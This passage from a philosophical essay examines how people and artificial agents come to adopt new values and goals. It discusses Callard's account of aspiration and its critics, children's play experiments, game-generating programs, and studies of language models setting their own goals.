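These conflict only if the standards for S2 have to come from S1, as they do in self-cultivation. For Callard, S2 sets the standard and S1 tries to live up to it. For example, someone learning to love music might pinch herself to stay awake at a concert. Taken alone, the pinching suggests that she doesn't appreciate the music. It counts as a response to the value of music only because it is a step towards listening without having to pinch herself.

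Jane's present desires cause her to go to class, and the classes help to cause her later love of music, so this doesn't require the future to cause the past. Only the justification runs backwards in time, in that her later appreciation makes her earlier reason a good one. On this view, people have to acquire a new final goal gradually and can't simply choose it, because they don't yet know what they would be choosing.

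But if approval by a later self were enough to justify a change, people would have a reason to acquire almost any value. The woman who takes the opera pill will be glad she did, and so will many people who join a cult. Callard restricts her account to changes for the better. According to *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson, 2024), Callard also denies that someone who wants to become a mobster is aspiring, because there is no real value for him to learn. This suggests that the value of music justifies Jane's efforts, and that her later self is just someone who can appreciate it.

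Callard responds to this suggestion by saying that the value of music guides beginners in an odd way, for instance by making them seek a teacher's approval, and that we can see this as guidance by music only in light of what it leads to. This is a good point about how to understand a beginner's behaviour, but it doesn't show that a beginner's reason comes from her later self. If Jane drops out after two weeks, there will never be a later Jane who loves music, but it may have been reasonable for her to try.

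### Whether ordinary reasons are enough

Katsafanas doubts that proleptic reasons are needed. He used to hate running and wanted to stop the whole time he ran. But he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, and he deliberately tried to make himself enjoy running. As it got easier, he began to notice things he liked about the running itself, such as his control over his fatigue, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. He had enough reason to run at every stage, though his reasons changed along the way.

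Katsafanas's story suggests a way out of the dilemma, which rests on whether a person's later values follow from their earlier ones. We wouldn't apply this test to beliefs. A detective may start with no opinion about the butler and end up convinced that he did it. Her conclusion doesn't follow from her initial beliefs, but it isn't an accident, because she found evidence along the way. Similarly, Katsafanas's first reasons for running put him in a position to discover others.

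The comparison works only if someone can find out that a thing is worth valuing by experiencing it. Ebels-Duggan (2017), in *Beyond Words*, argues that this is possible. She compares two students who think Shakespeare is a great writer. One has memorised a list of great writers, while the other has read the plays and begun to see what is good about them. The second student has the better kind of reason, although he may be unable to put it into words, and no description of the plays could have given it to him in advance. Ebels-Duggan also rejects the idea that love just happens to people, like a headache. If she is right, an experience can both cause someone to value something and give them a reason to.

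Someone who could come to love running doesn't yet love it, though a defender of the dilemma might say that Katsafanas must always have been the sort of person who would enjoy running, so the value was in him from the start. That argument resembles Rey's claim that a two-year-old already possesses SEVEN. Katsafanas may have been lucky to have the temperament for running, which would affect how much credit he deserves, but he still had reasons to adopt the value.

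Callard objects to explaining each action separately. Jane's desire for a chocolate bar might explain why she listens to an opera tonight, but it doesn't explain what she is trying to achieve overall. Katsafanas can reply that Jane also has an ordinary reason for the whole project, which is that she sees that people she respects value music and wants to understand why.

Callard is right that trust has limits here. A patient knows that she wants to be cured and can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor, whereas Jane's teacher can't appreciate music for her. But Jane only has to trust her teacher's judgment that music is worth the effort of getting to know.

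Jane may not even need to rely on trust. Wolfson suggests that such a student might have heard a piece that baffled and intrigued her, or read a critic who seemed to have heard more in it than she did. She can then already give a complete answer to why she is taking the class, which is that music interests her and she wants to learn more. Wolfson complains that Callard credits learners with a partial grasp of a value but then treats it as no grasp at all, so that a future grasp has to supply their reason for learning.

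Callard expects an objection of this kind. If Jane's early interest in music were enough to explain her progress, her case would be like that of the guest who learned to eat meat. Callard says early appreciation supports a learner only as the mud of a swamp supports someone standing in it. She admits that this metaphor needs explaining and gives the clearer example of university students. They differ from good shoppers, who know what they want before they buy it, and from small children, whose parents know it for them.

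This is a convincing description of students, but Wolfson can accept it. A curious student doesn't know what she will find, and she is hardly passive. Her curiosity also differs from the love of music she may develop, so the love isn't just an extension of a value she already had.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Callard is right that Jane doesn't use her present taste to judge whether she is succeeding. But the learner who wanted to do what Ana was doing also took its standard from someone else, and Jane can already represent and adopt the goal "hear what my teacher hears."

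Internalists about reasons think people have reason to do only what they could arrive at by reasoning well from their present desires. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that learning to value something new is a counterexample, because it doesn't satisfy the values one already has. An internalist can reply by distinguishing a reason to explore music from a reason to love it. Jane's curiosity gives her a reason to explore music now, and listening may later give her a reason to love it.

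### Making a vague goal specific

Callard contrasts her account of reasoning about ends with that of Henry Richardson and David Wiggins. On their account, people often start with an end too vague to plan for. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide whether it should be exciting or relaxing, and whether to spend it alone or with friends. A quiet evening with a film is itself an entertaining evening, rather than a means to one.

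People can adopt more serious goals this way. A retired nurse who wants to be useful might decide, after some thought, to teach refugees to read. This goal doesn't follow from her old one, because visiting prisoners would also have been useful. But her choice isn't an accident, and she may care about the new goal for its own sake, as what being useful now means for her.

The dilemma returns if we ask why she chose teaching. If she chose it because she loves books, her old values determined the choice. If nothing made her prefer it to visiting prisoners, the choice was arbitrary. Callard makes a similar point about Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between fighting for his country and staying with his mother. If he chooses his mother, he hasn't created a new value, since he already cared about her.

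Callard also points out that someone with a vague goal can separate what she knows from what she doesn't. A person who wants an entertaining evening, for example, knows she should finish her work in the afternoon, whatever she decides to do later. Jane's uncertainty, by contrast, affects everything she does. She can't tell whether she is listening well, and if we press her, she may not even be sure why she bought a bus pass to get to class.

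On Richardson's account, a person can choose a new final goal by reasoning, as long as it is a more specific form of a general goal she already has. This condition may be easier to meet than it appears. Callard says when she decided to study classics, she could have given only a vague reason, such as wanting "a fulfilling life". If that counts as a general goal, studying classics is one way to make it specific, but so is nearly everything else a person might do. The goal therefore can't explain why she chose classics.

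### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies choices whose value people can't know beforehand. *Become Your Future Self*, an article by DemystifySci, describes her example of deciding whether to become a vampire. Nobody can find out whether being a vampire is worth it without becoming one. Having a child is a more familiar case.

If Paul is right, a person deciding whether to have a child can't weigh the possible consequences by how much she wants them, because she doesn't know how much she would value life as a parent.

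The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit found a further difficulty, as Callard explains. Suppose a man rates life without children at 7 out of 10 and life with a child at 3. If he had a child, he would rate life without children at 2 and life with a child at 9. Having a child is the worse choice by his present ratings and the better choice by his later ones. Ullmann-Margalit thinks it would be arbitrary to favour either set, so even if the man knew all four numbers, he wouldn't know which two to use.

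According to Callard, Paul suggests that such a choice might still be rational for someone who wants to acquire new preferences. Callard objects that this gives the man the same reason to emigrate as to have a child, so it doesn't explain why he should choose one over the other.

On Paul's view, people can choose to have a transforming experience, but they can't choose the resulting values for their worth, because the experience causes those values. It is as if the woman took a pill to find out what it would make her love.

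The Philosophers' Magazine review of Callard's book contrasts this picture of a single decision, after which the change takes its own course, with her picture of a long activity. Which picture fits better probably depends on the case. Music students can learn a little at a time and give up whenever they like. Would-be parents can babysit and talk to other parents, though Wolfson points out that they can walk away from these experiences but not from their own child. Many parents also say they changed the moment they met their newborn.

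Callard reports that Paul, on similar grounds, considers it irrational for someone who wants a child but can't have one to grieve over this. According to DemystifySci, Callard answers that such people have lost the chance to get to know the value of being a parent. One could also reply that they often know something about that value already, for example from helping to bring up younger brothers.

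### Valuing what nobody values yet

Katsafanas notices that all of Callard's examples are conventional. There are already plenty of music lovers, doctors and parents for a beginner to learn from. The first person to value something has no such people to trust or imitate.

Suppose a shepherd lives in a place where nobody climbs hills for pleasure. She climbs one to look for a lost sheep, doesn't find it, and is surprised that she enjoyed the climb. The next day she climbs it again, although all her sheep are at home. After a few weeks she realises that she likes the steep parts more than the view, and starts looking for harder hills.

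The shepherd first climbed by accident, but she chose to go back because of what the climb had been like, and she gradually found out what she valued about it. Callard could accept most of this, since she says, in a passage Wolfson quotes, that aspirants don't start the process of aspiration themselves. But Callard couldn't say that the shepherd was modelling herself on people who already loved climbing.

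It is less clear how new the shepherd's value is. Wolfson doubts that new activities bring many new values. Only people who know gymnastics can see what is thrilling about an excellent pommel horse routine, but what they see is grace, strength and precision, which people valued long before there were pommel horses. Perhaps the shepherd has just found a new way to enjoy physical effort.

We could find out by offering her a substitute, such as digging ditches. If she would be just as happy doing that, she values the effort, but if she insists on the hill, she has come to value climbing.

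## What children's games and goal-setting programs show

Psychologists have watched children choose a harder way to do something for no obvious reason. Chu and Schulz tested 38 four- and five-year-olds in two rooms. One room had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils on the wall, some so high that the children had to jump for them. In the other, a spiral of coloured dots on the carpet led to a box of stickers, but a child could also walk straight to the box. Each child visited both rooms. In one, the experimenter asked for help getting a pencil or the stickers, and in the other she suggested playing a game to get them.

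When the experimenter asked for help, 31 of the 38 children did the job the easy way. When she suggested a game, 25 of 38 made it harder. The difference was clearest with the stickers, where 12 of 19 children at play took a detour, hopped or tiptoed, and none of the 19 helpers did. With the pencils, 13 of 19 children at play and 7 of 19 helpers took one from the wall, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

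The children at play seem to have given themselves a rule and followed it efficiently. Their actions weren't random. All 13 who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who didn't go straight to the stickers kept to the spiral.

The experimenters had laid out the spiral, so following it is weak evidence of invention. But two children did things nobody had planned for. One walked the spiral backwards, and the other went round five times, at one point taking the stickers and putting them back before the next lap. Still, a four-year-old presumably knows what "backwards" and "again" mean, so these goals were new in the same way as the lava rule.

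Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In Praise of Folly*, argue that foolish or unachievable goals are useful because a goal contains structured information that helps people think and plan. By judging their ideas against a goal, people can arrive at ideas that go beyond what they knew or could observe. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* mentions Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. Anyone who tries this needs a way to tell the spaces apart, a record of those already used and a plan for the ones that are always full. Hardly anyone would think about these things without the goal. An idle goal can therefore make other ideas reachable. It might also lead to a new primitive concept, as looking for the densest block may do for a pupil, but that needs separate evidence.

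### Ninety-eight games for one bedroom

The research in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* began with a larger collection of human goals, made up of 98 games. The researchers showed people a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, and asked each person to make up a scored game for one player. In one game, the player throws a ball at the wall and catches it, for one point each time. The researchers translated every game by hand into a small program that specifies what the player has to do and how many points that earns.

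They then counted the structures in these programs, ignoring the specific objects, so that "the player holds a ball" and "the player holds a block" were the same structure. Of the 126 different structures, the five most common made up almost half of all occurrences, while 63 occurred only once. The researchers take these one-off structures as evidence of creativity.

The 126 structures are better evidence of recombination than of invention. Each combines terms such as "once", "holds" and "in motion" from a single goal language, so all of them can be built from that language's existing terms. Any system that builds expressions from parts is likely to produce many of them only once. About half of the distinct words in a typical long text occur once, but that isn't evidence that the writer invented them. The count shows that people combine familiar parts in many ways, and therefore that many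 of their goals were newly formed.

The researchers built the goal language from an existing language for planning problems, which they extended when they came across games it couldn't express. Those games therefore went beyond the closure of the original language. But the language was the researchers' own, and the players may have had the missing concepts since childhood. Even the extended language didn't cover two games, which the researchers left out as too complex. One of them referred to the simulator's own controls. The researchers also say it isn't obvious how to write a goal like doing well in school as a program.

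Each player contributed only one game, so the data can't show whether anyone's range of goals grew. Davidson, Todd and colleagues, in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, asked people for up to five goals each and collected 394. Participants launched a ball past obstacles such as conveyor belts and portals. After trying a goal, they tended to rate it as harder if it required a more precise shot (r = 0.22), but their ratings beforehand showed no such pattern. They had apparently learned something about a goal they already had.

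Davidson and colleagues connect their programs with Fodor's language of thought, but they say that the programs' primitives may not match the ones people use. If they don't match, a game's inventor may always have been able to think of it, even if the programs can't express it.

### Two thousand games from a computer

The bedroom researchers also wrote a program to generate games. It scores each game g with a fitness function:

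f(g) = θ · φ(g)

Here φ(g) is a list of 89 numbers that describe the game, such as the size of its program and how much of what the game requires had been done by people in the room. θ contains a weight for each number, and f(g) is the weighted total. To find the weights, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of every human game by deleting part of its program and filling the gap at random. They then adjusted the weights so that the real games scored higher than the damaged ones.

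The search works like this:

1. The program generates random games from the goal language and sorts them into an archive with 2,000 cells. The cell depends on features such as how much ball-throwing or block-stacking the game includes.
2. It picks a game from the archive and changes it at random or combines it with another.
3. It puts the new game in the appropriate cell if that cell is empty or if the new game has a higher fitness than the one already there.

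The 98 human games fit into 47 of the 2,000 cells. Another 100 people rated human games, generated games from those 47 cells and generated games from the other cells, without knowing which were which. The human games and the generated games from the same cells got similar ratings on all seven scales, including fun, creativity and how human-like the game seemed. The raters often disagreed, so the study could have missed small differences.

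Games from the other cells did worse. Raters found them harder to understand and less fun than real games, and scored them about 1.4 points lower for human-likeness on a five-point scale. In one of these games, the player has to throw golf balls into a bin but loses four points for every ball that ends up there.

The games least like any that people had made therefore made the least sense to people. But raters didn't find them significantly less creative, and across all the games, those with higher fitness tended to get lower creativity ratings. This is understandable, because the program learned its standard of fitness from 98 existing games and so favours typical ones. Like the boy who tossed a coin to arrange a table, it gets variety from chance and uses a fixed standard to decide what to keep. Its games are newly formed, but the goal language and the 89 features never change. The program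 also doesn't play the games, so it represents goals without adopting them.

### Choosing a goal that will go better than expected

An agent that pursues its own goals needs some way to choose among them. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, suggests that it should choose the goal that it expects to go better than predicted. In his model, a goal g is one state from the agent's state space S. The reward R is 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. The value V of the agent's present state is the total reward it can expect, multiplied by a discount γ for each step of delay. The agent doesn't know V exactly, but it has an estimate, V̂. At each step t it gets a prediction error:

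δₜ = R(sₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

The error is positive if things turn out better than the agent predicted. Gershman ranks goals by the expected total of these errors, discounted in the same way as rewards:

U = E[Σ γᵗδₜ]

Substituting the definition of δₜ splits the sum into two parts:

Σ γᵗδₜ = Σ γᵗR(sₜ) + Σ [γᵗ⁺¹V̂(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗV̂(sₜ)]

The expected value of the first part is V. In the second part, the estimate for each later state appears once with a plus sign and once, at the next step, with a minus sign. These cancel out, leaving only −V̂(s₀), the estimate for the starting state. (This assumes that the estimates stay within some limit and that the agent doesn't update them during the calculation.) So

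U = V − V̂

Suppose the goal is two steps away, γ is 0.9 and the episode ends when the agent gets there. Then V is 0.9² = 0.81. If the agent's estimate at the start is 0.30, U is 0.51. We can check this by adding up the errors, using 0.50 and 0.80 as the estimates for the other two states.

| Step | State | Prediction error | Discounted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 0 + 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.150 |
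| 1 | Halfway | 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.22 | 0.198 |
| 2 | Goal | 1 + 0 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 0.162 |
| Total | | | 0.510 |

An agent that already knew the value was 0.81 would get a U of 0 and have no reason to go back. It would also get 0 for a goal it correctly believed was out of reach. Gershman thinks this may explain why children at play jump for pencils and walk round spirals, since the results are less predictable and children learn more about their own skills from them.

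Using U to make a choice raises a difficulty. V̂ is the agent's own estimate of V, so if the agent knew the difference between them, it could correct the estimate. It needs some other source of information, such as a record of which kinds of goal have gone better than expected. Gershman acknowledges that his framework isn't yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm.

The set of goals never grows, because every goal is a state in S. Gershman says that g could instead be a set of weights on the features of a state. This would allow more goals, but if the features were fixed, the range of goals would also be fixed. If the only features were whether each of two lamps was lit, the agent still couldn't want exactly one lamp lit, no matter which. Learning changes the agent's estimates, and so changes which goal it prefers, but not the rule it uses to rank goals.

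### Making goals from other goals

IMAGINE, an older program, can add goals to its own list. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, placed it in a simple two-dimensional world, where it can pick things up and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. A second program plays the part of a parent and describes what IMAGINE has done, and IMAGINE keeps these descriptions as goals.

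The program forms further goals by swapping words. It infers from "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" that "grasp" and "grow" are interchangeable. If it already has the goal "grasp green tree", it can set itself the goal "grow green tree", even if the parent has never mentioned growing plants.

A fixed grammar generates the 256 goals that are achievable in this world. Colas and colleagues kept some of them out of the parent's descriptions to use as a test. The agent achieved these goals 76% of the time if it had been imagining goals and 51% if it hadn't. Before it imagined the goal of growing plants, it brought them food as often as water, because animals grow with either. Once it started practising, it brought water more often, because only water made the plants grow.

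More than half of the goals the program generated were impossible, such as growing a red lamp. All of the goals were new combinations of familiar words.

The agent's first lessons are harder for a Fodorian to explain. The agent starts without any language, and nothing in its input marks an object as a plant. It learns what "plant" applies to by training a neural network on the parent's descriptions. If Shea is right about such networks, the agent might have become able to express goals about plants that it couldn't express before. But the input does specify whether an object is a cactus, a tree and so on, so one could define PLANT as a list of these types. As with the lamps, using camera images as input would make a better test.

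### Language models that choose goals or write them

Language models start with a vast range of concepts from human writing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models and 175 people chose goals in a potion-brewing game. On each turn, the player picked one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe. People got no extra pay for learning the recipes, but they gradually explored them, and their approaches varied. Most of the models either kept making one potion they had worked out or did badly, and repeated runs of the same model were very similar. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

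Molinaro and colleagues used entropy to measure how varied a player's choices were. A player who chose all six potions equally often would score ln 6, or about 1.79, and one who always chose the same potion would score 0. Players could not add a seventh potion, so even the most inventive player could not score above 1.79, and the experiment studied only how players selected among the existing six.

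In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) had a language model write goals for a separate agent, which learned to achieve them by trial and error. The model read the source code of a computer game and wrote each goal as a short Python program. The program for making a stone pickaxe checks whether the player has one. It also lists what the player needs first, such as wood and stone, and names an earlier program for getting each of them.

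The system keeps a new goal only if a language model judges it novel and feasible and the agent's success rate rises by at least five percentage points with practice. In the longest runs, the archive grew to about 90 goals. One was to walk to the edge of the lit area in a dark mine, and a later one was to walk there and place a torch. Each torch moves the edge further out, so an agent that keeps pursuing these two goals ends up exploring the mine.

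Using earlier goals as named parts is a form of chunking. Bornemann and colleagues measured how much it helped by comparing it with having a language model write out the complete sequence of steps for each goal. Across 22 achievements in a simpler version of the game, the agent's median success rate was 94.8% with the named parts and 38.9% with the full sequences. The full sequences did worse because the language model made more mistakes when it had to list every step, and because a fixed sequence couldn't adapt to changes in the agent's situation. We would expect such mistakes from a system with limited capacity, so it is fair to call some of the longer goals newly reachable.

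The language model could write Python from the start, so it could already express all 90 goals. The researchers also gave it a list of skill categories to draw on. When it had less information about the game, its results depended heavily on what it had learned before the experiment.

It is also unclear whose goals these are. The language model writes the test for success but doesn't play, while the agent that plays receives only the reward and a numerical code for the goal's name. Neither one alone represents the goal, pursues it and checks whether it has succeeded.

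### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, studied a system that does all three. They gave the language model Claude Opus 4.7 a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left it there for thirty hours without a task. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored. Every hour the island reset, and the model lost everything except its saved notes. The researchers ran thirteen copies separately.

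One copy spelled out its name in cubes and went bowling with the rock. Another arranged eight cubes around a monument and set out to hop from cube to cube without touching the ground, a game much like that of the child on the rug. A third checked its record of fifty juggling catches and found that the cube had never really left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules, changing its own standard of success.

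The model's training data presumably included descriptions of bowling, juggling and not touching the floor, so these goals were at most newly formed. Cloos and colleagues also classified the activities using a fixed list, which limited the variety they could detect.

The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so anything the copies learned had to be in their notes. After thirty hours, they got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point within an hour, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. Six copies discovered that throwing a block while jumping sends it much higher, which the island's designers hadn't known. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one copy's notes, it took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the highest point, up from 60 seconds.

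This is good evidence that the notes carried the skill. But they were in English, so a newcomer could presumably have understood them immediately. The trick made some outcomes achievable and made it sensible to aim for height records that would otherwise have been hopeless, but it did not expand what the model could express.

It is harder to say whether any copy came to value an activity for its own sake. One took a farewell walk among scattered blocks that would soon disappear. It may have cared about the blocks in some way, or it may have been continuing the kind of story its instructions began. Cloos and colleagues describe the behaviour but don't try to settle whether the system enjoys anything.

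### The cases compared

| Case | Fixed beforehand | What changed | Sense of "new" it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and Schulz: children at play | The rooms and what to fetch | The rules children set themselves | Newly formed |
| *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*: human games | The bedroom and the need for a score | The games people put together | Newly formed |
| *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*: generated games | The final goal language and 89 features | The archive of 2,000 games | Newly formed |
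| Davidson and colleagues: ball-launching goals | The levels and the types of obstacle | People's goals and their views of the difficulty | Newly formed |
| Gershman: choosing by prediction error | The state space and the ranking rule | Estimates of value | None |
| Colas and colleagues: IMAGINE | The grammar and the object features | The list of goals and the meanings of words | Newly formed, perhaps newly expressible |
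| Molinaro and colleagues: potions | Six goals | Knowledge of the recipes | None |
| Bornemann and colleagues: goals in Python | Python, the game and the skill categories | The archive and the agent's skills | Newly formed and newly reachable |
| Cloos and colleagues: the island | The model's weights and the island | The notes | Newly formed and newly reachable |

### How to tell growth from better search

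None of these studies tested directly whether a goal lay outside an agent's original closure. To do that, researchers would need an agent whose starting concepts they knew, which rules out children and language models. The experiment could go like this:

1. Build an agent that sees through a camera and states its goals using a short list of concepts, such as colours, positions, AND, OR and NOT. Let it also form new features from the images and use them in its goals.
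2. Save a copy of the agent, then let the original play with blocks for a long time.
3. Pick a goal that the original has set itself, such as building towers that will stay up. Show it thousands of pictures of towers and record which ones it counts as successes.
4. Give the saved copy these answers, a thousand times as long to think and unlimited space for notes, but don't let it form new features. Ask it for the shortest description of the goal that fits all the answers.
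5. Test the description on towers made of blocks with unfamiliar shapes.

If the description works on the new towers, the goal was within the agent's original closure, and playing only helped the agent find it. If the description fails and the copy has to lengthen it for every new batch of towers, it is probably just a list of cases, like the six ways of dividing four blocks. That would be evidence that the goal space had grown.

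The copy might also fail because it hadn't searched well enough. To check this, the researchers could include complicated goals they had built from the starting concepts. If the copy couldn't find those either, they could conclude very little from its failure with the towers.

They could also adapt the erasure test from the island. Removing the learned feature from the original should take away its goal of building stable towers but leave its other goals alone. They could then give the saved copy either the original's notes, written in the old vocabulary, or the feature itself. If the notes were enough, the original had only searched better, but if the copy needed the feature, the original had gained something its old concepts couldn't supply.

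The result would depend on what counts as the agent's starting language. If that language included every pixel and a full programming language, the copy could describe the goal by writing out the original's entire neural network, so nothing the original learned would be newly expressible. But the description might be millions of symbols long, while the original could use a single feature, and that difference would be a gain by Rule and Piantadosi's measure.
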